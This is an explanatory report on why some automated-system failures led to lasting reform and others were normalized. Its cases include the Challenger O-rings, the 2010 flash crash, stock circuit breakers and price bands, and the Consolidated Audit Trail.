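# Why some failures of automated systems produced lasting reform and others came to be accepted as normal

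## What counts as lasting reform, and how failures come to be accepted

On May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. Nobody died, but regulators were still extending the resulting controls in 2026. Some failures of automated systems that did kill people led to much less reform.

Automated systems, such as trading programs, radiation machines, flight-control software and AI models, act without a person approving each step. When one fails badly, its owner usually repairs it, but failures vary widely in whether they lead to changes at other firms or to changes that outlast the news coverage. Well-documented cases include the 2010 "flash crash"; Knight Capital, a trading firm that a faulty program nearly ruined in 2012; the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s; and the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that crashed in 2018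 and 2019 after its software pushed the nose down. Newer, less settled cases include the entries in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, and the 2025 and 2026 incidents involving frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the time.

### A scale of four steps

A control is a device, rule or procedure meant to prevent a failure or limit its harm. The controls introduced after different failures vary in how widely they apply and how long they last.

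| Step | What follows the failure | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| No change | At most blame, apology or compensation | Nobody |
| Patch | A repair of the one fault or product that failed | Nobody beyond the firm that makes the repair |
| Industry-wide rule | A new control with binding force | Every firm in the same business |
| Lasting reform | An industry-wide control that is still in force years later, has seen use or enforcement, and changes with conditions | Every firm in the same business, including later arrivals |

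In *Governing after crisis*, the political scientists Boin, McConnell and 't Hart (2008) sort the aftermath of crises into fine tuning, which leaves core political values alone; policy reform, which alters principles that are normally hard to change; and the rare paradigm shift, in which a government abandons a whole approach. Because their scale measures depth, a rule limiting how far a share price may move would rank low however well it worked. Reach and durability therefore seem better measures for failures of automated systems. Boin and colleagues admit that placing a case always takes a value judgement. Placing one on the four steps does too, mostly when deciding whether it is a rule or a lasting reform.

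Three questions help show whether a reform has lasted. Is the control still in force years later? Has anyone used or enforced it, for instance by halting trading, refusing an approval or fining a violator? Have the people in charge revised it as the technology and industry changed?

To count as lasting reform, a rule must be used as well as remain in force, because a rule that nobody has ever applied may have no effect. Use is hard to judge for a safety device that rarely needs to act, so regular inspection and testing have to serve as the evidence instead. Revisions should count only if they keep the control matched to the danger, since an industry can also revise a rule until it no longer constrains anyone.

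The price bands that US stock exchanges adopted after the flash crash are an example of useful revision. The exchanges filed their plan in April 2011. Fifteen years later, after some exchanges had received permission to trade 23 hours a day, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, approved bands for the hours between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m. These are expected to start on December 6, 2026. Under the SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026), the overnight bands are a first phase, and the exchanges are to collect evidence on them before proposing a permanent version.

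The tests also mean that no recent change can count as lasting reform. A law passed in 2026 after an AI incident may last, but nobody can know that yet.

Normalization is the opposite of lasting reform. A failure has become normal when it happens repeatedly, the people responsible know about it and treat it as ordinary, and no new control follows, or only a nominal one that exists on paper but lacks the power or money to stop anything. A single accident with no response counts as "no change". Acceptance tends to leave evidence that an outsider can look for, such as a form that lists the fault as an acceptable risk or a standing budget for the damage.

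### Normalization of deviance and the Challenger O-rings

*System Effects*, sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of NASA's two lost space shuttles, describes how organisations can drift into that state through a series of decisions that each look reasonable. She calls this the normalization of deviance, in which an organisation comes to treat repeated warning signs as acceptable because nothing terrible has followed yet. Her 1996 book on the Challenger disaster popularised the idea, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

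The shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against the burning gas inside. The designers did not expect hot gas to touch the rings. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident reported in 1986 that a pressure test in 1977 had shown the joint opening under load when it should have closed. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall center, wrote that leaving the design unchanged would be unacceptable, but NASA kept the basic design. On the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. The shuttle came home safely, and nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the next launch.

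More erosion turned up in February 1984. By then the booster's maker, Morton Thiokol, had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory ring missing 0.095 inches had still sealed. That margin of about five percent became the argument for flying. Meanwhile, engineers had raised the air pressure they used to check the joints for leaks. The higher pressure blew holes in the protective putty, which gave hot gas a path to the rings. Only one of the first nine flights had shown damage in the joints between segments, but after the pressure reached 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of flights did.

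In June 1985 inspectors took apart a nozzle joint from an earlier flight and found the first ring eroded by 0.171 inches, nearly twice the model's maximum. The ring had never sealed, and gas had begun to erode the backup ring. Lawrence Mulloy, NASA's booster manager, imposed a launch constraint, a formal bar on flying until engineers had either solved the problem or justified going ahead. He then waived it for every later flight. On January 23, 1986, someone marked the problem closed in the tracking system, which Mulloy said was a mistake. Challenger launched five days later with its joints at about 31 degrees Fahrenheit. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53. A joint failed and all seven crew members died.

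Vaughan stresses that everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, and attributes the problem to how they interpreted it. When a clean flight followed a damaged one, engineers thought they had fixed the fault. They thought a rare event, such as the record cold of January 1985, was unlikely to recur. When damage kept appearing, they took it as a sign that the machine was behaving as predicted. The first decision to fly set a precedent for later ones, and tight schedules and budgets favoured continuing. The senior reviewers who might have objected relied on the project's own engineers for information.

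The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of the second shuttle, compares NASA's experience base to an elastic waistband that stretched to hold each larger deviation. The report's agreement with Vaughan is weaker support than it looks, because NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) records that she largely wrote the chapter containing this comparison.

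Evidence gathered by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident makes it hard to fully accept the view, held by Vaughan and the board, that the danger signals look strong mainly in retrospect. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned a vice president in writing that a failed joint could kill the crew. On the night before the launch, managers compared only the flights with damaged rings, so they missed that all four launches with joints at 63 degrees or below had damage, compared with three of twenty at 66 or above. Misread signals explain fairly well why managers kept approving flights, but hierarchy and schedule pressure probably better explain why alarmed engineers could not stop them.

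Afterwards NASA redesigned its problem tracking, brought astronauts into the launch decision and set up a headquarters safety office. But Vaughan recounts that the office never received the direct authority the Commission had asked for, and that safety staff at NASA's separate centers still got their funding from the activities they were supposed to check. The office is a fair example of a nominal control. Budget cuts later shrank the safety workforce again. Insulating foam had been striking shuttles for years, and NASA had come to class the strikes as a maintenance matter by 2003, when one piece fatally damaged Columbia. Vaughan cautions that after a second disaster it is easy to overlook any accidents the reforms had prevented in between.

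### Normal accidents

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, used the word "normal" for something different. *Normal Accidents* (1984), which built on an earlier paper about the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, locates the danger in the structure of the system. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw, and in a tightly coupled one, trouble spreads before anyone can step in. In Perrow's example, a dam is tightly coupled because one failed component takes others with it, whereas a university is complex but loosely coupled, since someone can fill in for an absent teacher and a mistaken decision can be corrected later. When a system is both complex and tightly coupled, a small local failure will occasionally cascade until everything is down, even if no one ignored a warning.

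If that is right, a patch removes one way for disaster to happen and leaves an unknown number of others. Perrow concluded that a system of this kind perhaps should not exist if it could also cause a catastrophe. A less drastic response is to loosen the coupling. Circuit breakers, which automatically halt trading when prices move too far, do this by giving people time to find out what is happening.

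Perrow's theory has critics. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, an essay that applies it to aviation, points out that complexity and tight coupling do not produce an accident on their own, so the definition needs tightening. Boin and colleagues cite "high-reliability organisations" that put safety first and do learn from error, though they add that most public bodies are nothing like that. Challenger also fits the theory badly, because one known part failed in a way that engineers had described on paper. Whether Perrow's or Vaughan's theory better explains a failure matters for the remedy. A stronger safety office might have saved Challenger, but it might do little against an interaction that nobody has imagined.

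### Why attention does not guarantee learning

Reform requires someone with authority to act, and they usually act only when a problem has attracted attention. The political scientist Thomas Birkland has long studied focusing events, which are sudden, harmful and visible events that draw public and official attention to a problem. Such events can open what John Kingdon, another political scientist, called a policy window, a short period in which new proposals are more likely than usual to succeed.

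Many opportunities for reform pass with nothing done. *Governing after crisis* includes a comparison of two disasters, the contamination of drinking water in Walkerton, Ontario, in 2000 and the collapse of a banquet hall in Jerusalem in 2001. Inquiries found regulatory failure to be a major cause of both. Ontario overhauled its regulation but Israel did not, a difference the comparison explains mainly by the two countries' politics and culture. More generally, Boin and colleagues see leaders after a crisis as caught between the need to show willingness to change and the need to reassure people that the system they are responsible for is basically sound.

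Speed is a further problem. People with a favourite policy will push it through an open window whether or not it has much to do with the event. Birkland, in *Can Investigations of Disasters Go beyond Rhetoric to Yield Meaningful Lessons?* (2013), sorts official responses into five patterns:

- Officials change policy abruptly with little or no inquiry, as with the USA Patriot Act after the attacks of September 11, 2001.
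- An investigation states the obvious or covers official tracks. Birkland's example is the White House report on Hurricane Katrina.
- Investigators report and policy changes, but the changes have little to do with the recommendations.
- A careful investigation leads to no change, because of cost, delay or opposition.
- A careful investigation leads to changes that follow from its findings.

Birkland counts only the last as the ideal of learning. He calls reports from the first three "fantasy learning documents", adapting a phrase from the sociologist Lee Clarke, who had called many disaster plans fantasy documents. These reports present lessons as learned without real inquiry, and their purpose is largely rhetorical.

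How much people learn from a failure is separate from its place on the four-step scale. An excellent investigation can change nothing. A lasting reform is not necessarily wise, since a hasty law can stay in force for decades without anyone having learned from the failure.

A single investigation also does not always fit one pattern. Birkland's model of real learning is the Columbia board, whose report led NASA to inspect heat shields much more closely and to protect the wings from foam. Vaughan, who worked on the board's staff, found that its advice on organisation had less effect. NASA hired a contractor to measure and change its culture, and 40 percent of those surveyed replied. The plan narrowed to training managers to listen and encouraging engineers to speak up, and no longer addressed schedule pressure or the distribution of power, which the board had also blamed. At least in those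 first years, the organisational reform came much closer to fantasy than the technical repairs, which rested on real learning.

### What a handful of famous cases can show

The flash crash, Knight Capital, the Therac-25 and the 737 MAX are suitable for comparison because they are well documented and enough years have passed to follow the reforms. Scholars of regulation often choose cases this way. In *Learning from Regulatory Disasters*, Black (2014) chose five cases, including the Deepwater Horizon oil well blowout and an epidemic of leaky buildings in New Zealand, because they were uncontroversial examples and an independent body had investigated each one extensively.

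Full independent inquiries provide rich evidence, but relying on them skews the sample. An inquiry is a sign that a failure drew attention, so failures that received one were probably more likely than most to lead to reform. Failures that people came to accept are the most likely to have left no report, which makes them hard to sample. Famous cases therefore cannot show how often failures lead to reform, though they can show how a particular reform held up or decayed.

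There are also only four cases, and they differ in industry, decade, regulator and number of deaths, so almost any of these differences could seem to explain the result. The AI Incident Database adds more cases, but only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Statistical and experimental studies of near misses (events that could have caused serious harm but did not) and of forgetting offer a separate check because they rely less on famous failures.

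Hindsight also distorts these cases, because everyone now knows which warnings mattered. Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules* reports that Vaughan tried to avoid this by spending years on documents NASA staff had written before the accident, and only then interviewing people, because she expected that such a public disaster would have coloured their memories. For any of these failures, what people wrote beforehand is better evidence of what they knew than what they told an inquiry later.

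## The 2010 flash crash and the limits on stock prices

US share prices were already falling on Thursday, May 6, 2010, as investors worried about Greek government debt. By 2 p.m. the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, had fallen about 1.5 percent, a bad but not unusual loss. The crash began in the market for the E-mini, a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Traders who expect the whole market to fall often sell E-minis before shares, and share prices usually follow within moments.

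### Twenty minutes on May 6

Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, released the fullest account of the crash in a joint report in September 2010. The report is on the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* page, along with other official documents.

At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth over $4 billion, to protect its portfolio against further falls. Its program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The sale took about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken the firm more than five hours.

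The program's flaw was that it used trading volume to judge how many contracts the market could absorb. Much of the volume that afternoon came from high-frequency trading firms, whose computers hold a contract for a few seconds and pass it on. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts with each other and everyone else but ended up holding only about 200 more than before. Volume rose even though almost nobody was buying contracts to keep, so the program sold faster.

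By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts. At 2:45:28 the buy orders waiting in the E-mini market totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of that morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and soon began to rise.

Individual shares fell further. Many trading firms had set their systems to stop when prices moved too fast, and some that normally stood ready to buy pulled out. Orders to sell at any available price were then matched with "stub quotes", placeholder bids, some as low as a cent, that dealers posted only because exchange rules required them to quote a price. In *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, her testimony to a Senate subcommittee two weeks later, SEC chair Mary Schapiro (2010) described a stock that opened and closed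 above $40 but traded at a penny in between. Procter & Gamble fell by about 36 percent. More than a quarter of all exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which are baskets of securities that trade like a single share, briefly lost over half their value.

The Dow reached its low at 2:47, down 9.16 percent from the previous day's close, and then regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. After the market closed, exchange officials agreed to cancel every trade made between 2:40 and 3:00 at a price at least 60 percent away from the last price before 2:40. They canceled trades in 326 securities.

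The cancellations treated similar sellers differently. Someone who had sold at a 65 percent loss got the shares back, but someone who had sold at a 55 percent loss did not. The cancellations also penalised firms that had bought while others were leaving the market. Such a firm would often have sold something else to offset its risk, and cancelling its purchase left it with only the offsetting sale. So the industry had its own reasons to prefer a limit that everyone knew in advance.

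### An unsettled cause

CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, objected to the attention the staff report gave to the big sale. It called the sale legitimate hedging by a manager with a $75 billion portfolio, and pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3 percent of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9 percent of the volume while the program was running. CME Group was defending its own market and customer, and its argument is not very persuasive. The full day's volume hardly matters when the market ran out of buyers in a quarter of an hour, and the 9 percent share reflects how the firm had set the program. But the company was right that a sale of this size does not normally cause a crash. Bart Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, concluded in his statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit" and blamed a nervous, thinning market as well as the sale.

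In April 2015 US authorities offered a different explanation when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, with spoofing, which means placing large orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead other traders. He pleaded guilty in 2016. In its complaint, the CFTC claimed only that Sarao's orders had contributed to an imbalance between sellers and buyers. fi-desk's *CFTC & SEC*, a trade-press article about a later case, overstates this claim when it reports that the CFTC attributed the 2010 crash to a lone trader's manipulation. By the government's own account, Sarao's program stopped shortly before the steepest part of the fall. The spoofing seems more likely to have weakened an already fragile market than to have set off the crash.

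None of this delayed the reform. The exchanges filed their first new rules in the same week that CFTC and SEC staff issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), on which the commissions themselves took no view. When Schapiro testified on May 20, the SEC was working with six hypotheses and could not yet completely rule out a typing error or computer hacking.

Rules written before anyone knows the cause can easily miss it, as Birkland's examples of hasty policy suggest. The risk was smaller here because a limit on price movements works the same way whether the trouble comes from a clumsy program, a spoofer or a typing error. The exchanges also made the rules temporary, so they could correct a poor first attempt. The SEC addressed more specific weaknesses in November 2010, when it approved a ban on stub quotes and adopted a rule requiring brokers to check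 their own orders. It later ordered a single database of all trading because investigators had needed months to reconstruct the afternoon's events.

### Market-wide circuit breakers since 1987

Regulators had used trading halts before. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6 percent in a day, and a presidential task force recommended what became the first market-wide circuit breakers. The exchanges introduced them in 1988, with triggers fixed in index points. As the market rose, the same number of points came to represent a much smaller percentage fall. The breakers tripped for the first time in October 1997, on a drop of about 7 percent that many people thought too small to justify closing the market. The next year, the exchanges replaced the point triggers with thresholds of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

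These circuit breakers did not halt trading on May 6. The index fell 9.16 percent, less than the lowest threshold of 10 percent, and even a 10 percent fall would not have stopped trading, because the rules waived that halt after 2:30 p.m. The breakers also depended on the index, and a single company's shares could trade at a penny without moving it much.

The exchanges therefore tightened the old market-wide control and added a new one for single stocks. Since April 2013, a fall of 7 percent in the S&P 500 from the previous close has halted all US share trading for 15 minutes. A fall of 13 percent brings another 15-minute halt, and a fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day. The first two halts do not apply in the last 35 minutes of the session.

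The new thresholds went unused for almost seven years. Then, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread, the 7 percent breaker tripped on March 9, 12, 16 and 18, 2020. Under the 2010 thresholds, trading would not have halted on March 9, since the index closed down 7.6 percent. The fall did not reach 13 percent on any of the four days, although it came close on March 16, at about 12 percent. The halts may have helped, but the Federal Reserve also made emergency interventions that month, and four days are too few to separate the two effects. The four days do show that the breakers worked mechanically and that the exchanges were willing to use them. The SEC made the revised breakers permanent in 2022.

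### From pauses to price bands

The first control for single stocks began as a pilot in June 2010. If a stock in the S&P 500 moved more than 10 percent within five minutes, trading in it stopped everywhere for five minutes so that buyers could return. The exchanges later extended the pilot to nearly all listed shares.

The single-stock circuit breaker reacted only after a trade had happened. One mistaken order at a price far from the market's could halt trading in a healthy company's stock, and the bad trade still had to be cancelled. In April 2011 the exchanges proposed a replacement, limit up-limit down (LULD), which prevents such trades. The SEC approved it in May 2012, again as a pilot, and it began operating on April 8, 2013.

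LULD sets a price band around each stock, and nobody may trade the stock outside that band. The middle of the band is the reference price, normally the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. The band's width depends on the stock. Tier 1 covers stocks in the S&P 500 and the Russell 1000, a broader index of large companies, along with heavily traded funds. Tier 2 covers nearly everything else.

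| Previous closing price | Tier 1 band | Tier 2 band |
|---|---|---|
| Above $3.00 | 5% either side | 10% either side |
| $0.75 to $3.00 | 20% either side | 20% either side |
| Below $0.75 | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less | 15 cents or 75%, whichever is less |

The bands double in width during the last 25 minutes of the trading day for Tier 1 stocks and for Tier 2 stocks priced at $3.00 or less.

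The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) illustrates the calculation with a Tier 1 stock whose reference price is $25.00. Five percent of that is $1.25, so the band runs from $23.75 to $26.25. If sellers lower their prices until the cheapest offer on any exchange is $23.75, the stock enters a limit state. Normal trading continues if buyers take the shares offered at that price or the sellers withdraw. If neither happens within 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes. The same rule applies if the highest bid reaches $26.25.

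The band moves with the market. If the five-minute average falls to $24.00, the reference price follows, because the change is more than the required 1 percent, and the new band runs from $22.80 to $25.20. A stock can therefore still lose half its value in a day, provided it falls over some minutes and through real trades at prices in between. It cannot go from $40 to a penny in one step, because with a reference price of $40 and a 5 percent band, the lowest possible trade would be at $38.

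A stock can also enter a straddle state. This happens, for example, when the highest bid for the $25 stock has dropped to $23.50, below the band, while the lowest offer is still inside it at $26.00. Nobody can trade against that bid. Trading does not pause automatically, but the exchange that lists the stock may declare a pause. Straddle states are very common and mostly reflect low interest in a stock rather than panic.

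### Six extensions and a permanent rule

The LULD pilot lasted six years because the SEC extended it six times before making it permanent on April 11, 2019. The delay seems to have been useful, since the expiry date gave the exchanges a reason to keep collecting data, and their assessments exposed faults that they then repaired.

The SEC (2019) relied on several pieces of evidence when it made the plan permanent. Days on which a single stock had six or more cancelled trades were less frequent under the plan than under the earlier pauses or before any pauses existed. SEC economists found that LULD had reduced extreme, short-lived price swings compared with the earlier pauses, although the result depended on the method they used. Over 90 percent of limit states ended in less than five seconds, well before a pause was due.

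The fall in cancellations is limited evidence that the plan worked, because a rule that forbids trades at absurd prices will almost by definition leave fewer of them to cancel. The exchanges that ran the plan also wrote the assessment. The SEC economists' work is better evidence, though comparing one period with another cannot fully separate the effect of LULD from that of calmer markets.

Claudia Moise and Paca Flaherty, two SEC economists, found, however, that pauses and cancelled trades in Tier 2 stocks had increased when LULD replaced the earlier system. The SEC replied that their data came from before a 2016 fix. Until then, if a stock opened without a trade, its first reference price could be badly wrong, which made the band around it wrong too. Pauses dropped significantly after the exchanges corrected this, so the SEC's explanation is plausible. It also means that for its first three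 years LULD caused some of the disruption it was supposed to prevent.

### August 24, 2015

The most serious malfunction came on a Monday morning when fears about China's economy sent US shares down sharply at the opening. There were nearly 1,300 trading pauses that day, most of them in ETFs. Many stocks opened late or at unreliable prices. An ETF's value depends on the shares it holds, so while trading in those shares was delayed or paused, dealers could not tell what the ETF should cost and held back from trading it. ETFs then fell far below the value of their holdings, hit their price bands and stopped trading. Trading often resumed five minutes later at another poor price, and the ETF hit its band again.

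The pattern fits Perrow's account of accidents. A pause loosens the coupling within one stock, but shares and funds depend on each other's prices, and hundreds of separate pauses interacted in a way the designers had not planned for.

The exchanges made their main fixes in November 2017, more than two years later. No exchange may now resume trading in a paused stock until the exchange that lists it has held a reopening auction, which brings buyers and sellers together to set a single price. If the auction produces no price within the permitted range, it runs longer and the range gradually widens. The exchanges reported that the new procedure worked in the turbulent markets of February 2018. But the SEC acknowledged that they had not published any data analysis of its effects by the time the plan became permanent, and that there had been no other morning like August 24 to test it.

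Because of this uncertainty, the SEC attached conditions when it made the limits permanent. The exchanges must publish statistics every quarter and an assessment every year, and must report on any major market event if the SEC asks. These requirements matter for whether the limits stay useful, because a permanent rule, unlike a pilot, does not have to be defended periodically to stay in force.

The plan had little opposition by then. The SEC received three comment letters on making it permanent, all in favour. The signatories of one included BlackRock, Vanguard, Citadel Securities and Jane Street, some of the largest investors and trading firms in the country. There was more disagreement about who should run it. Representatives of investment funds and brokers wanted seats on the operating committee, where only the exchanges and the brokerage industry's self-regulator have a vote. The SEC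 said this was outside the scope of the proposal.

### Do halts make things worse?

Economists have long suspected that the prospect of a trading halt can pull prices toward the level that triggers it. If traders expect the market to close at a certain price, those who want to sell will hurry to do so first, which pushes the price to the limit sooner. The best-known example is China, which in January 2016 introduced a 15-minute halt when its main share index fell 5 percent and a full closure when it fell 7 percent. Both tripped on the first day. On the fourth day, the market reopened after the first halt and reached the 7 percent limit within about two minutes. The authorities suspended the system that night.

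The Chinese thresholds were very close together, so anyone still holding shares after the first halt had good reason to sell quickly. The US thresholds are further apart, and the four halts of March 2020 did not set off a rush of selling towards the 13 percent threshold. For single stocks, the magnet effect concerns how a price reaches the edge of its band. The large share of limit states that end within seconds is sometimes cited as reassurance, but it isn't quite the right evidence because it shows what happens after the price gets there.

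The other objection, which has firmer support, is that a market cannot establish what a company is worth while trading is stopped or the right price lies outside the band. Until the 2019 changes, bands were twice as wide for the first 15 minutes of the day and narrowed abruptly at 9:45. According to the comment letters, over 21 percent of all limit states and pauses occurred in the five minutes after this narrowing, many of them in stocks whose dealers had not yet updated their quotes. Several large firms added that on August 24, 2015, the narrowing interfered just as prices were recovering.

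The exchanges proposed to use the narrower bands from the start of the day. They estimated from a simulation that limit states and pauses in that period could quadruple for ordinary stocks and triple for exchange-traded products. They expected traders to adapt by quoting closer to the market. The SEC accepted this, but conceded that narrower bands might harm price discovery and asked for a later check. In 2025 the first 15 minutes of trading produced about seven pauses a day across the market. That seems tolerable in a market with more than 10,000 securities, whatever effect the change had on the rate of pauses.

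### The bands today

LULD is now triggered every trading day. The LULD Plan Operating Committee counted 97,195 limit states in 2025, up 29 percent from the year before, and 10,763 trading pauses, up 22.5 percent. About one limit state in nine led to a pause. About 65 percent of the pauses were in Tier 2 company shares priced at $3 or more, which make up 41 percent of all securities, so the pauses mainly affect smaller companies rather than the well-known ones that made headlines in 2010.

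The committee saw no need to recalibrate the bands. It may be right, but the report doesn't adequately explain two years of rising counts. The report's comparison tables also contain spreadsheet error codes in place of several percentages, which may mean that few people read these reports closely.

The committee spent most of its effort on the overnight bands. Private trading venues had offered overnight trading for some years, and the exchanges were due to join them in December 2026. The committee therefore made a proposal without first analysing the issue in an annual report, its usual practice for new issues. The SEC approved the proposal, Amendment No. 27, on August 5, 2026.

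The overnight bands are much cruder than the daytime ones. They stay fixed all night and use two reference prices, the official closing price and the last sale as of 7:45 p.m. The lower limit is 20 percent below the lower of the two, and the upper limit is 20 percent above the higher. If a stock closes at $25 and then rises to $27 in evening trading, it can trade overnight between $20.00 and $32.40. During the day, a large company's stock at $25 would have a band only $2.50 wide.

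The limits protect low-priced stocks even less. For any stock that closes at $1 or more, each limit must be at least $3 away from its reference price. A $10 stock can therefore move 30 percent in either direction. A $2 stock has no effective floor, because its lower limit would be below zero.

Reaching a limit at night does not trigger a pause, but the listing exchange can choose to halt a stock. The halt lasts for the rest of the night, on the theory that more buyers and sellers will be around in the morning. This leaves more to human judgement than the daytime system does.

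Nobody sent the SEC a comment on the amendment. The silence probably reflects agreement, since the 20 percent limit copies what the private venues already used. It also shows how little attention the limits now get outside the industry. It took a crash and a Senate hearing to get limits on single stocks in 2010, but in 2026 a committee of exchanges extended them to a new danger before any accident had happened.

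Overnight trading started on schedule. ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026) put the opening at 9 p.m. on December 6, and the Associated Press' *Wall Street was up all night as 1st day of 23-hour trading* (2026) reported the next day that the markets had opened. The price bands were due to start at the same time. Two days earlier, Kevin Tyrrell, the New York Stock Exchange's chief product officer, had said that the session would have 20 percent limits, according to EconoTimes' *NYSE plans overnight stock trading with 20% price limits* (2026). ABC News' account of the launch did not mention the bands. They apply to little trading so far, as overnight trades made up only 0.8 percent of US volume in the second quarter of 2026. The first systematic evidence on how the bands perform should come in the exchanges' quarterly report for January to March 2027.

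## The trading database ordered after the same crash

After the flash crash the SEC also required a single database of every order in the US stock and options markets, the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT). It took 14 years to finish, cost several times its estimate and led to repeated lawsuits. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind the rule behind it but keep the database. The CAT and the price limits came from the same regulator after the same event, so the crash's size and publicity cannot explain why the price limits have fared so much better.

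### What the database records

Suppose an investor sends a broker an order, and the broker splits it between two exchanges. One half turns into a trade and the broker cancels the other. Every firm that handles the order reports its own step, as the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains. The database is run by a subsidiary of the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's self-regulator, which links the reports in a chain and gives the chain one number. A coded customer number lets investigators follow one customer across several brokers without seeing a name.

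Investigators previously relied mainly on "blue sheets", questionnaires sent to brokers and made electronic in the late 1980s. Blue sheets list only completed trades, so a spoofer's cancelled orders never appear. Orders were recorded in separate audit trails that Nasdaq's operator and the options exchanges had built after settlements with the SEC in 1996 and 2000. Combining these sources was slow and prone to error.

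That is a large part of why regulators needed until September 2010 to reconstruct the May crash. The CAT would have solved only part of the problem, because it covers shares and options but not futures, and the crash began in E-mini futures.

### From proposal to full operation

The SEC proposed the database as Rule 613 on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the crash. Schapiro, then the SEC's chair, said the database would let regulators quickly reconstruct trading, according to the legal news site JD Supra.

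Agencies seldom write a rule of this size in under three weeks, so SEC staff had very probably started before May 6. The SEC's stated reasons also fit an older project, since the proposal described existing audit trails as limited in scope and effectiveness and stressed the detection of fraud and manipulation. The long reconstruction had barely begun, so it cannot have prompted the proposal, though it may well have helped get the rule adopted in July 2012. The crash looks like a policy window, in Kingdon's sense, for something regulators already wanted. Schiffrin (2025) gives the crash a larger role in *The SEC Must Not Kill The CAT*, calling it the impetus for the database.

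The political opening after the crash did not speed up the database's construction. Rule 613 left the design to the exchanges and FINRA, and the SEC approved their plan only in November 2016. In April 2020 the SEC allowed brokers to begin reporting in five phases. The exchanges and FINRA told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was fully in place. Two more episodes worth reconstructing had occurred in the meantime. Exchange-traded funds ran into trouble in August 2015, before the plan was approved, and trading halted across the market four times in March 2020, before brokers had started to report.

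The finished system is also slower than the one proposed in 2010, which called for reports in real time where possible. The 2012 rule gave firms until the next morning. The CAT can therefore help explain a crash only after it is too late to stop it.

### Costs and who controls them

In 2010 the SEC expected the database to cost $4 billion initially and about $2.1 billion a year, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Proposes Consolidated Audit Trail*, a law firm's note to clients. Those sums probably included what brokers would spend on their own systems, which the database's later budgets leave out. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running the central database would cost about $55.8 million a year. The first budget for 2025 was more than $248 million.

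Much of the overrun came from trading volume. The 2016 plan allowed for 58 billion records a day, or about 14.6 trillion a year, and in 2024 the CAT took in 154 trillion. Options were a big part of the increase. The options markets produced 8.8 billion quotes on a typical day in January 2017 and 243.8 billion by March 2025. The database handled more than ten times the expected volume for about four and a half times the expected money, so each record cost less than planned.

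But volume can't be the whole explanation, because costs fell quickly once the SEC pushed. ThinkAdvisor's *SEC to Review Trade Data Collection* (2025) reported that Paul Atkins, the SEC's new chair, ordered a review in May 2025 and complained that investors end up bearing the cost. That September the SEC excused the operators from some requirements, and in March 2026 it approved a spending cap. The 2026 budget had fallen from about $156 million to about $147 million by March, according to *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, an article from the Securities Industry and Financial Markets Association (SIFMA), the brokers' main trade body. Some of the savings came from cutting back the work itself. For example, the operators no longer have to link each order to market-wide price data, which include the limit up-limit down bands.

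SIFMA blames the way the CAT is run. Its members and their customers pay most of the cost but have no vote. The SEC uses the data without paying for them, so it has had little reason to economise. A committee controls the CAT, and every exchange has a vote on it, even when one company owns several. FINRA has objected that four corporate groups hold 21 of the 27 votes. Brokers may only advise the committee, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2022 that the law does not allow outsiders to vote on such committees. SIFMA has an obvious interest in paying less, but its diagnosis seems right, because hardly anyone with power over the CAT's budget or requirements bore much of the cost.

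Part of this complaint went to court. The American Securities Association, a trade group that led the industry's opposition, and the trading firm Citadel Securities challenged the funding arrangements, which let exchanges pass their share of the costs on to brokers. On July 25, 2025, the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit threw out the SEC order approving them. In September the exchanges filed a replacement that bars them from creating new fees to pass on their share, according to PolicyRisk's *Exchanges Overhaul Costs for Trade Audit Trail* (2025).

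The SEC approved the new model in March 2026. The exchanges and FINRA pay a third of the cost, the buyer's broker pays a third and the seller's broker pays a third. The association returned to court within days. The model is temporary, because nobody may bill brokers under it after March 31, 2028.

### Privacy

The original plan would have put investors' names, addresses, birth dates and Social Security numbers in one place. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda compared the CAT to something from a dystopian surveillance state. Another lawsuit, *Davidson v. Atkins*, challenges the SEC's authority to order the database at all.

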